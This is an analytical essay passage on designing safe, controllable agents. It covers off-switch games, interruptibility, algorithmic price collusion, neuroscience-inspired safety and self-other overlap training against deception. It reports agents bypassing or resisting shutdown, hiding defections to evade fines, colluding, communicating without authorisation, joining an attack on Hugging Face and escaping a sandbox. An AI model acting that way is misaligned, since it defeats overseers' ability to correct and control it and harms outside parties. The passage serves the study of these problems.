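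In 2008, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter reported that experiment participants in some societies punished generous contributors as well as free riders. This weakens the incentive to cooperate. Suppose defecting gains a player 2 and each punishment reduces its target's payoff by 3. If players punish 70% of defectors and 20% of cooperators, the net deterrent is (0.7 − 0.2) × 3 = 1.5, which is less than the gain from defecting. A designer should therefore let agents sanction only conduct that someone else can verify, or give the power to sanction to a third party.

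Punishing may also be a poor strategy for the punisher. Dreber and colleagues, also in 2008, studied repeated games in which players could cooperate, defect or pay to punish, and found that those who earned the most tended not to punish. Uncooperative partners could explain both the punishing and the low earnings. But if punishing itself lowers earnings, agents trained on their own rewards would learn to stop, and the deterrent would disappear. A designer could reimburse agents for justified punishments or replace punishment with a contract under which defectors pay a fine to their victims.

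### Are rules easier to control than preferences?

An overseer can read a contract and raise its fine, whereas a preference trained into a neural network is hard to inspect and takes more training to change. This is a good argument for contracts when agents read the rules before acting, as the language models in *CoopEval* did, but an agent that learns only from its rewards may have to pay the new fine several times before its behaviour changes.

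People can also read a rule without being able to predict its effects. Few people reading the equal-shares rule would have expected it to leave nearly everyone with nothing. The effects of the fine above 2 are easier to predict because it makes cooperation the better choice in every case, and a designer who values predictability should prefer rules with this property.

Even a clear rule gives the overseer control only if something enforces it. OpenAI had introduced an explicit rule for stopping suspicious processes only weeks before engineers reportedly had to end a training run by hand. Agents also have a reason to attack the enforcer, because an agent that can alter the enforcer's records or block its payments no longer has to obey the contract.

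Agents can also game a rule without breaking the enforcement system. Suppose an agent can spend 1 to hide a defection, which cuts its chance of paying the fine of 3 from 100% to 30%. It then expects

5 − 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 3.1

which is slightly more than the 3 it gets by cooperating. Raising the fine to 4 lowers this to 2.8, so the overseer can correct the problem with one change. But if the agent learns to hide so well that it pays only 10% of the time, the fine has to be above 10, and any cooperator fined by mistake then loses more than three rounds' worth of cooperation.

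Preferences handle unforeseen cases better than contracts do. Suppose an agent discovers a third action, such as delaying its partner's work, that gives it 4 and its partner 0.5. The contract doesn't mention delays, so a selfish agent chooses this action. For an agent with the guilt weight of 0.6 used earlier, the action is worth only 4 − 0.6 × 3.5 = 1.9, less than the 3 from cooperating, so it refrains. This works only if the agent measures its partner's payoff correctly. The overseer can later amend the contract to cover delays, which is good enough for harms that someone will notice and can repair, but not for irreversible ones.

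The claim therefore holds best where an outsider can verify the relevant conduct and impose the penalty. It is weaker when agents write their own contracts, as they did in *CoopEval*, unless the overseer has to approve those contracts. The overseer also has to keep the institution running, because selfish agents lose its incentive to cooperate once it ends.

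## Cooperation with a human overseer and collusion among agents

Whether cooperation makes agents safer depends on whom they cooperate with. A contract between two agents protects only those two agents. Their overseer also needs them to accept correction, and other people may need protection from agents that work well together.

### The assistance game and the off switch

In an assistance game, a person and an agent receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's preferences, so the agent has no competing interests of its own. The agent is uncertain what those preferences are and treats the person's actions as evidence of them. Hadfield-Menell and others introduced the first version in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

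*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to shutdown. A robot considering an action can take it without consulting a person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The person knows which, but the robot knows only the probabilities. Its options are worth:

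acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

switching itself off: 0

waiting for a perfect judge: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is best because the person stops the action only when it would do harm. In general, if U is the action's value to the person, then

gain from waiting = min(E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0))

The first term is the benefit the robot would forgo by switching itself off, here 8. The second is the harm it would risk by acting at once, here 4. Neither can be negative, so a robot whose human overseer judges perfectly never gains by disabling its off switch. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, it strictly prefers to wait for the human's decision.

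This works only because the person's decision carries information. If something pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

### Errors, confidence and wrong beliefs

People make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The car judges the toddler correctly, but the off switch then works only for people the agent considers competent, and an agent could underrate a competent overseer.

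The agent also tolerates fewer errors as it becomes more confident that its action is good:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

At 99%, even a perfect judge adds only 0.2, so the robot won't wait if asking costs more than that in the person's time.

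One reply is that a well-informed agent does little damage by acting alone. If the agent is 99% confident and that confidence is justified, the person loses only 0.2 on average compared with perfect supervision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to represent the agent's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. An agent that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants would defer more but be less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

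The agent's beliefs may also be wrong from the start. Suppose the robot in the example mistakenly rules out the bad outcome. It then values acting at 10 and waiting at 10(1 − e), so it bypasses anyone who might make a mistake. If the person presses the switch, the robot treats this as an error.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) builds a similar case from a programming error. One action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the agent value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty agent then prefers the risky action whatever the person says, since both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In 5% of games, the agent is faulty and the action is harmful, so the person loses an average of 2.5 per game from these cases. No instructions can offset this loss, because the person can never gain more than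 2.

Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to it, the person can order the safe alternative and shut the agent down if it disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. This works only until the agent finds a way around the button. Rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown is no better. A large reward makes a working agent shut down as well, and a reward that exactly offsets what the agent loses by shutting down fails if the agent can gain even slightly by avoiding the button.

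Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified piece of code instead of on all the agent's beliefs being correct. This is persuasive because an off switch is meant for cases where something else has already gone wrong. He also considers a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the agent obeys for a while and checks how well its model predicts the person's instructions. This can detect some errors, but the agent may still resist correction if others go undetected.

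An agent's model of a person is very likely to contain some error. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the relationship between people's preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any model in common use. They also work out how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before an agent draws the wrong conclusions about preferences. Some simplifications are therefore harmless, but a designer can't tell which without knowing how people depart from the model.

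### Information the person doesn't have

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both:

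| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks permission but can't tell the user which code it has. A user with version 1.0 expects −1 on average and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 expects 2 and agrees. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does best if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, for an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even when the user is perfectly rational and the assistant is perfectly loyal, the best policy has the assistant sometimes bypass the off switch.

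If the assistant can tell the user which code it has, the user always chooses correctly, and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions.

However, giving the user more information, or adding a channel that carries only short messages, can make the assistant defer less under the best policy, although it never lowers the payoff the two can achieve. An agent that observes far more than its overseer has time to read can't pass everything on, so this problem is likely to grow as agents become more capable.

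In assistance games, controllability depends on whether deferring raises the expected payoff. An overseer who wants a stop command that always works may have to accept a lower payoff, such as 1 instead of 1.75 in the file example. The model is also very simple. It assumes one decision, a rational person and no penalty for asking, and Garber and colleagues note that Freedman and Gleave showed the original result requires the last assumption.

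### Learners that ignore interruptions

Most reinforcement learners don't reason about why someone stopped them, but interruptions can still affect what they learn, as when A2C learned to press the button in the warehouse corridor. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) looks for agents that don't learn to prevent or seek further interruptions as a result of being interrupted. It proves that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that SARSA needs only a small change to become so.

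Suppose a robot can reach a goal worth 10 through a corridor, but an operator sends it back to its dock half the time. Going back is worth 2, and a detour that avoids the operator is worth 8. Ignoring discounting, the two algorithms learn these values for entering the corridor:

Q-learning: max(10, 2) = 10

SARSA: ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6

The Q-learner still prefers the corridor, because its update uses the best action available there, whatever the operator makes it do. SARSA's update uses the action actually taken next, so the interruptions lower its estimate of the corridor's value and it learns to take the detour. To prevent this, the designer can update SARSA with the action it would have taken if nobody had interrupted.

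Q-learning ignores interruptions for the same reason it walked along the cliff edge in Jensen's simulation. The modified version of SARSA accounts for its own random moves but not the operator's interventions, so it can stay away from the cliff without learning to avoid the operator.

The learner's records must also be accurate. If the program records that the robot chose to go forward and ended up at the dock, even a Q-learner will lower its estimate for going forward. This is why Rainbow's indifference to interruption depended on how the program recorded an interrupted move. A2C learns from the rewards that actually follow its moves, so it resembles SARSA in this respect.

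Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their work as complementary to this result. They study when the best policy lets a person switch the agent off, while Orseau and Armstrong study when interruptions leave learning undisturbed. A safely interruptible agent may still avoid shutdown for other reasons. A language model, for example, can learn from text that a stopped program never finishes its task. When several agents work together, stopping one may lower the others' rewards, giving them a reason to keep it running.

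### Why cooperation mechanisms can sustain collusion

Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma are two sellers. "Cooperating" means keeping the price high, and "defecting" means undercutting the other seller. The earlier results still hold, so grim trigger, enough guilt, or a contract that fines price cuts can each sustain high prices.

The argument behind these examples has three steps:

1. A cooperation mechanism works by changing what the agents in a group gain from cooperating and defecting with each other.
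2. Unless someone adds them, the effects on people outside the group don't enter that calculation.
3. The mechanism therefore works equally well whether the group's cooperation helps outsiders or harms them.

Not every cooperation mechanism will produce collusion. An authority can refuse to enforce a contract that fixes prices, or a designer can give agents a social preference that includes customers. But agents that meet repeatedly may learn to reward and punish each other without anyone's approval.

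### Pricing algorithms that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in a simulated market. In each session of the main experiment, two Q-learners repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each chose from 15 prices, ranging from below the competitive level to above the monopoly level, and remembered only the last round's prices. They couldn't communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. They chose at random at first and explored less over time.

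A session ended when neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, or after a billion rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. They measured the result as

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average gain was between 70% and 90% across these combinations. If one algorithm cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Collusion weakened with three or four sellers but remained substantial.

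Two other results suggest that this was more than a failure to learn. First, when Calvano and colleagues made the algorithms much less patient, with a discount factor of 0.35, the average gain fell to 16%. As much as 12% could have come from the coarse list of prices. Second, in a setting they examined more closely, each algorithm was playing a best reply to the other in about half the sessions. On average, an algorithm could have gained only about 0.2% by changing its strategy.

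An overseer could have predicted high profits but not the exact prices. In that setting, the two algorithms settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions and on different constant prices in 37%, while in the rest prices moved in cycles.

The main weakness is that the algorithms, with average settings, took 850,000 rounds to settle, or about 97 years if they changed prices every hour. However, prices began to rise much earlier, and other algorithms may learn faster. If real-world algorithms learn to collude this way, competition law may struggle to address it, because it typically targets explicit agreements and these algorithms collude without one.

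### Collusion or poor exploration

High prices don't prove collusion, because an algorithm may have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Abada and Lambin (2023) studied a small number of independent learners that bought and sold a storable good, with an application to batteries. The learners quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, but Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration, rather than great sophistication, could be the cause. They found that a regulator could improve the outcome by requiring decentralised learning or by intervening while the algorithms learned.

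Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, compared Q-learners that explored at random with Q-learners that started with very optimistic estimates for every price and tried each one until its results fell short of the estimate. In the first test, neither kind had any memory, so they couldn't punish a price cut. The random explorers nearly always settled on the lowest price above cost, about 1.07 for a product that cost 1 to make. The optimistic learners settled on much higher prices, even though they could have profitably undercut each other. Geng and colleagues' optimistic Q-learners cooperated by mistake in much the same way.

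When the random explorers could remember the last round and were patient enough, they earned more than 80% of monopoly profits and punished price cuts. Poor exploration therefore explains some high prices, but not these. However, the algorithms in the 2020 experiment weren't ideal strategists. Epivent and Lambin found that they also learned to punish price increases. Calvano and colleagues call this puzzling, though a grim trigger strategy would do the same.

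Customers pay the same high price whether algorithms keep prices high by mistake or by punishing price cuts, but the remedies differ. Better algorithms should help in the first case. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploited the seemingly collusive ones, and they argue that advances in algorithms may sometimes solve the problem. In the second case, better learning may only help the algorithms collude sooner and more stably. A regulator can distinguish the two cases by forcing one algorithm to cut its price and watching whether the other retaliates.

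All these experiments used simulated markets. Studies of real markets, including German petrol stations and Amazon, suggest that pricing algorithms may raise prices, but Calvano and colleagues note that such studies usually can't identify the cause.

The results also complicate the case for limiting exploration. Stopping a seller's algorithm from trying unusual prices may make it easier to predict, but may also keep it from discovering that a lower price would be more profitable.

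### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated without permission, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, though they describe the agents they used as often unreliable.

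This was collusion because the agents cooperated at the expense of their overseer and another company. METR reports that some agents even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Designers usually hope cooperation mechanisms will produce this willingness to give something up for others.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the unauthorised communication to earlier training in which the company allowed some agents to work together. OpenAI believes agents without this permission generalised from that training. If so, teaching agents to cooperate on approved tasks also made them more likely to cooperate on unapproved ones. But no published experiment has compared similar agents trained with and without teamwork.

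Agents also deferred to the wrong party. One paused because it recognised that an action was unauthorised, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents refused to take part, and some objected to particular plans. About 500 agents communicated but didn't join the attack. They may not all have refused, since some may have finished their runs before it began.

### Cooperation with people without a bloc

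The pricing algorithms made money for their owners at customers' expense, while OpenAI's agents acted against their own overseer. Making agents more obedient could have helped in the second case but not in the first, because even perfectly loyal agents might learn to keep prices high if each seller wanted only profit.

To prevent harm to customers, a designer can include them in the agents' social preferences. Suppose customers gain 5 if one seller cuts its price and 9 if both do. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus w times the payoffs of the others it cares about. If the other seller keeps its price high, the agent's options are worth:

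| | Cares only about the other seller | Also cares about customers |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps its price high** | 3 + 3w | 3 + 3w |
| **Cuts its price** | 5 | 5 + 5w |

An agent that cares only about the other seller keeps its price high once w is above ⅔. One that also cares about customers always cuts its price, even if the other seller has already done so, since a high price is then worth 10w and a low one 1 + 10w. The preference prevents collusion only because it includes everyone affected. Such a preference requires a reliable measure of customers' welfare, and a company that profits from high prices has little reason to build it into its agent. A regulator would probably have to require it or limit how the algorithms learn.

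A designer can restrict whom agents cooperate with, and on what, when those agents might act against their overseer. OpenAI planned to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their permissions even when other agents try to persuade them otherwise. It also planned to reward them for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is impossible. This second plan addresses one reason the agents banded together, since 93% of the tasks they discussed were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI announced these plans less than a month before another agent left its sandbox in September 2026, so that incident provides little evidence about whether such training works.

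Agents could also learn to report unauthorised cooperation to a person. OpenAI's account includes agents that refused and others that objected to the plans, but none that alerted its staff. Copies of the same model that read the same messages don't decide independently, so if one finds a reason to stay silent, the others may well find it too. If 700 agents did decide independently, each with a 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance of at least one report would be more than 99.9%. Using different models would make the agents' decisions less alike, and the overseer would also need a reporting channel that the other agents can't block.

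## Whether people are a good model for safe agents

Fear systems, guilt about being ahead and the urge to punish defectors all began as descriptions of people or animals. Designers borrowed them because people mostly survive their own learning and mostly get along. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, make the general case for this kind of borrowing. They point out that people are the only known agents with general intelligence, and argue that studying the biology behind human safety is a promising route to safe AI. The argument needs four premises:

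1. People explore the world safely and cooperate.
2. Identifiable mechanisms in the brain explain why.
3. Engineers can copy those mechanisms without the faults that accompany them in people.
4. The mechanisms would still work in an agent with different abilities and no body.

Mineault and colleagues raise the objection that people aren't safe, noting that they wage war, favour their own group and are open to manipulation. Copying one admirable person wouldn't solve this, since even identical twins can lead very different lives. They propose instead that engineers copy only particular good properties, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate. They expect this to be easiest if engineers copy the problem a brain system solves, or the procedure it uses, without simulating its cells. For example, a designer can adopt the rule "withdraw more after surprises" without building an amygdala.

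### How much of human safety is in the brain

Mineault and colleagues attribute human cooperation "in part" to the brain's architecture, but they also credit societies that discourage harm. In public goods experiments, contributions rose once participants could punish each other, which suggests that society's part is large. A designer who copied those participants perfectly but didn't let the copies punish each other should therefore expect lower contributions.

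People's good behaviour may depend less on upbringing than on law. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, discusses the limits of upbringing in *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*. Parents often succeed in shaping a child who lives with them, but the child may grow up, move to a distant city and find that other habits fit better. Byrnes expects the same of an agent that keeps learning after its release. Its lasting behaviour would depend mainly on its built-in rewards and its environment, and much less on its early training. If he is right, engineers could copy the built-in rewards that help make people safe, but would still need a substitute for courts, employers and neighbours.

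Human-level care is also a weaker standard for agents than for people, even if engineers can reproduce it exactly, because one person has limited power while an agent can run as many copies. Suppose a careful person faces ten risky decisions a day and gets one in 100,000 disastrously wrong. That person causes a disaster about once in 27 years, but a company that runs 10,000 copies of an agent with the same judgement should expect one a day. The copies would also share their blind spots, so a trick that fools one would probably fool the rest.

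### Danger outside and damage inside

The evidence for specific brain mechanisms is much better. Mahajan and Seymour divide them by the kind of threat they handle. Some, such as a separate fear system and an inborn caution about new things, protect an animal from external danger. Animals can also learn from watching others get hurt, which is far safer than making the same mistake themselves.

Other mechanisms serve what Mahajan and Seymour call self-preservation, protecting the body's integrity. These mechanisms rely on interoception, the brain's sense of the state of its body. Engineers do something similar when they have a robot predict its own sensor readings. If a command should turn a wheel by 90 degrees but the sensor measures 60, the difference suggests a fault.

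Mahajan and Seymour find a "conspicuous scarcity" of frameworks that handle both kinds of threat together. This is a serious gap because the two can call for opposite actions. Suppose a robot with a cracked leg is standing in the path of a vehicle. Walking would do 3 units of damage to the leg, while staying carries a 30% chance of a collision that would do 20 units of damage, or 6 on average, so the robot should walk. A fixed rule against loading a damaged leg would keep it in the road, and a fear system with no information about the leg would make it run even from trivial threats.

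Animals have some way of settling such conflicts. Acute danger can trigger the body's own pain relief, which helps an injured animal escape, whereas anxiety before the danger arrives makes animals more cautious. No single model yet explains both responses.

The review concludes that AI research offers precise ways to specify what a safe agent should optimise, while neuroscience describes the many ways animals stay safe in practice. Methods that change the objective are usually easier to analyse but need strong assumptions, such as a measurable cost. Methods that change exploration often need less computation and are closer to biology, but they can give the agent lasting biases.

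Mahajan and Seymour describe animals as making a shifting compromise between safety, reward, control and mental effort. An animal may knowingly accept danger to win a fight over resources. This flexibility, like hunger's suppression of pain, is more useful to the animal than to an overseer who wants a firm bound.

### Self-preservation and the off switch

Mahajan and Seymour hope their work will help engineers design "self-preserving" AI. Self-preservation is a large part of safety for an animal, but it could be one of the faults that selective copying should leave out of an artificial agent.

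In the off-switch example, acting at once was worth 4 to the robot and waiting for a person with perfect judgment was worth 8, because the person would stop the action in the 20% of cases where it would do 20 units of harm. If the designer gives the robot a penalty of k for being switched off, waiting is worth only 8 − 0.2k. Waiting is then better only if k is below 20, the size of the harm. In general, such a robot accepts correction only when the average harm that a shutdown would prevent exceeds the value it places on staying on. It would therefore bypass the switch first in cases of minor harm, which are probably the most common.

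Self-preservation doesn't have to take this form. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built homeostatic agents, which earn reward by keeping an internal energy level near a set point, much as a body regulates its temperature. The agent's drive, D, is the squared distance from the set point, and each step's reward is β(old D − new D). Over many steps, the intermediate values cancel. Leaving out discounting,

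total future reward = β(D now − D at the end)

A well-fed agent has a D of 0, so it loses nothing if someone switches it off. But with β = 100, a hungry agent whose energy is 0.5 below the set point has a D of 0.25, so it can gain 25 by staying on long enough to eat.

One of the experiments gives indirect support for this. An agent with access to food could carry some to a trapped partner, and the run ended for both if either one starved. Agents that could see their partner's energy level, but whose reward didn't depend on it, survived for only about 350 steps, close to the 333 or so that a partner lasts if it starts at the set point and never eats. Sharing would have prolonged the agent's own run, but its reward gave it no reason to do that. Yoshida and Man didn't test shutdown, and small networks may have failed to learn that sharing would prolong the run. Still, the formula shows that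 a designer can make a robot protect its body without rewarding it for staying on.

An agent without the drive can still have reasons to resist shutdown. Byrnes argues that a sufficiently good planner will treat shutdown as an obstacle to its goals and plan around it, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. He attributes this to preferences about the distant future, which give an agent a reason to keep its options open. People combine these preferences with others, including principles about how to act. He thinks a brain-like agent might do the same, but says researchers still have to work out how.

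### Copying too much or too little

Selective copying also assumes that good and bad traits have separate causes, but Byrnes suspects that some share a cause. He traces both enforcing norms and seeking status to one human drive, which he calls Approval Reward. His essay *Social drives 1* (2025) links compassion and dehumanization to another drive, Sympathy Reward. If he is right, a designer who wants only the compassion would have to redesign the drive rather than copy it.

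A designer can also copy too little. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, gave simulated agents a model of their partner and a separate empathy weight, λ:

value of an action = (1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff

This reward is the plain altruist's reward on a different scale. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, an agent with λ above 0.4 should cooperate with anyone. In simulations of 100 rounds, pairs with the same λ cooperated in half the rounds when λ was about 0.4 and in more than 80% when it was 0.5. Without empathy, a better model of the partner didn't produce cooperation.

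But an agent with λ = 0.6 cooperated with a completely selfish partner and earned 5 less per round. It could predict the defections but had no reason to stop cooperating. People who care about others can also resent exploitation, and the agents with both guilt and envy had a similar defence. Albarracin and colleagues copied people's concern for others but not their resentment, so their agent had no way to withdraw its help.

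### Matching self and other in a language model

The best-known attempt to transfer empathy to language models is self-other overlap. Brain-imaging studies have found that the brains of extreme altruists respond more similarly to their own distress and other people's, while the brains of people with psychopathic traits respond less similarly to their own pain and other people's. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to produce a comparable overlap in a neural network and see whether it reduced deception.

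They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. One described the model as planning to steal an item and asked which room it would suggest to itself. The other put a burglar called Bob in the model's place. They ran the model on both and compared its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at one layer:

overlap loss = average of (activation for self − activation for Bob)²

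Training then adjusted the model to reduce this loss. In the main test, the model plays someone who wants to steal an expensive object. Bob wants it too and asks where it is. Sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. Two further tests used different stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room. Before training, all three models deceived in nearly every case in these two tests.

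| Model | Burglar test, before | Told to be honest | Burglar test, after | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

The training had little effect on general ability. Scores on a standard test of conversation stayed about the same for the smallest model and fell by about 5% for the other two. The models could still identify where Bob believed an object to be, with at least 95% accuracy on average, so the training hadn't simply made them confuse him with themselves.

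These effects are large, but their meaning is less clear. The training prompts closely resemble the burglar test, so a model might have learned to name the room with the wanted item without becoming more honest in general. The larger models' results in the treasure hunt count against this explanation, while Mistral's result fits it. For Gemma, the first measure of overlap across the network didn't change. Carauleanu and colleagues then tried a different set of layers and found a reduction there, so it is uncertain whether greater overlap caused the honesty.

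The test also rewards a model for telling a burglar where the valuables are. An overseer would want an agent to be honest with the overseer but keep a password from a thief.

Carauleanu and colleagues also tested a small reinforcement learning agent that earned reward for luring a second agent to a false goal. After overlap training, it moved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, even though the reward for deception was still in place. Before this training, overlap alone could distinguish deceptive agents from honest ones, with 94% accuracy from 100 to 500 episodes and 100% from larger samples. An overseer might therefore use low overlap as a warning sign. But training that raises overlap directly could make this sign unreliable, because a deceptive agent might then score high too.

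*Artificial Empathy* (2026) calls the method "primarily intuition-driven" and notes that it depends on correctly locating how a model represents itself and others. This criticism is reasonable because the brain scans measured how people respond to distress, while the training matched responses to questions about rooms. Using the same name for both doesn't show that they are the same mechanism.

### Empathy without a shared body

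The homeostatic agents show why a body may matter. In the food-sharing experiments, seeing a partner's energy level did not lead an agent to help. It shared food reliably only when its own drive included half of its partner's:

D = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

Yoshida and Man then hid the partner's energy level and showed the agent only an outward expression of it, similar to a facial expression. The agent learned how its own expressions corresponded to its energy, and used this to estimate its partner's energy. With both the coupling and this information, pairs survived for 2,625 to 2,812 steps on average, compared with 342 to 356 with the information alone.

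This worked because both agents expressed their needs in the same way. Suppose instead that an agent's display is twice its need, while a person's is half theirs. A person with a need of 8 would show 4, which the agent would read as a need of 2. It would then neglect the person even though it cared about their welfare. A language model has no hunger or pain of its own to teach it how displays correspond to needs. It would have to learn what people need from their words and behaviour, which brings back the problem of measuring welfare correctly.

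Byrnes replies to the general objection that intelligence requires a body. He cites the writer Christopher Nolan, who had lifelong quadriplegia, and adds that engineers could supply a virtual body if one proved necessary. This is persuasive about intelligence but less so about empathy, because a virtual body would help the agent understand people only if it produced signals like those of a human body.

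Mechanisms that protect an agent from danger have transferred better. The robot that learned separately from pain and reward could navigate real mazes, probably because it had a body and places worth avoiding, which is the kind of problem fear evolved to solve.

### An unwritten reward function

Byrnes accepts much of the case for learning from the brain but thinks the hardest part remains unsolved. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his division of the brain into a learning subsystem, which acquires knowledge during life, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the goals and rewards that shape this learning. Byrnes places the steering subsystem mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and argues that even the desire for justice ultimately comes from its rewards.

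As evidence, he notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and social behaviour. He also points out that learning alone produces no concern for others. A game-playing program whose reward is always zero will act at random forever and never begin to care about justice. The theory is controversial. Many evolutionary psychologists reject his claim that the cortex starts without built-in knowledge.

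On this view, a future brain-like agent would have a reward function in its code, and the wrong one would make it indifferent to human welfare. Byrnes says nobody knows what function to write. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* treats human social drives only as a possible starting point. Byrnes wants researchers to work out how those drives operate and to build a field of reward function design, because reinforcement learning research has paid far more attention to maximising rewards than to choosing them.

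A more radical position is that safe AI doesn't need to resemble a brain. Language models provide some support for this. Byrnes himself observes that they can mostly follow instructions sensibly, and attributes this to a form of imitation learning unlike anything in biology. He warns that this benefit won't carry over to brain-like agents or to reinforcement learning agents in general. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, so his warning may increasingly apply to them.

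The case against copying people is especially strong for controllability, because animals faced no selection pressure to accept being switched off or rewritten. Researchers didn't need to study brains to find that Q-learning can keep interruptions from affecting what it learns, and a shield can block an action without making the agent afraid of it.

### Ideas, evidence and guarantees

Much of the disagreement comes from not distinguishing between three uses of neuroscience. The least demanding use is as a source of ideas. Researchers drew on theories of empathy to invent self-other overlap, but the models' test results would be just as good if those theories were wrong. A designer who uses neuroscience this way still has to show that the design works.

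Neuroscience can also provide evidence that a design will work, and this evidence is stronger the more closely the agent's situation resembles the animal's. Psychologists distinguish understanding another's state from caring about it, and brain studies suggest that the two are partly separate. The same division appeared in simulations by Yoshida and Man and by Albarracin and colleagues, where information about a partner didn't produce help unless the partner's welfare also mattered to the agent. This agreement is good evidence that designers need to build in both understanding and concern. It is much weaker evidence about how strong the concern should be in an agent that runs as thousands of copies.

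Evolution favors mechanisms that let enough animals reproduce, even if most die young. If a pair of fish produces 100 young and 98 die before breeding, the population stays the same size. Their fear of predators may be an evolutionary success even though it doesn't save most of the fish that have it. An overseer who wants a guaranteed bound on harm therefore has to derive it from the agent's own design and environment, even if every part of the design came from a brain.
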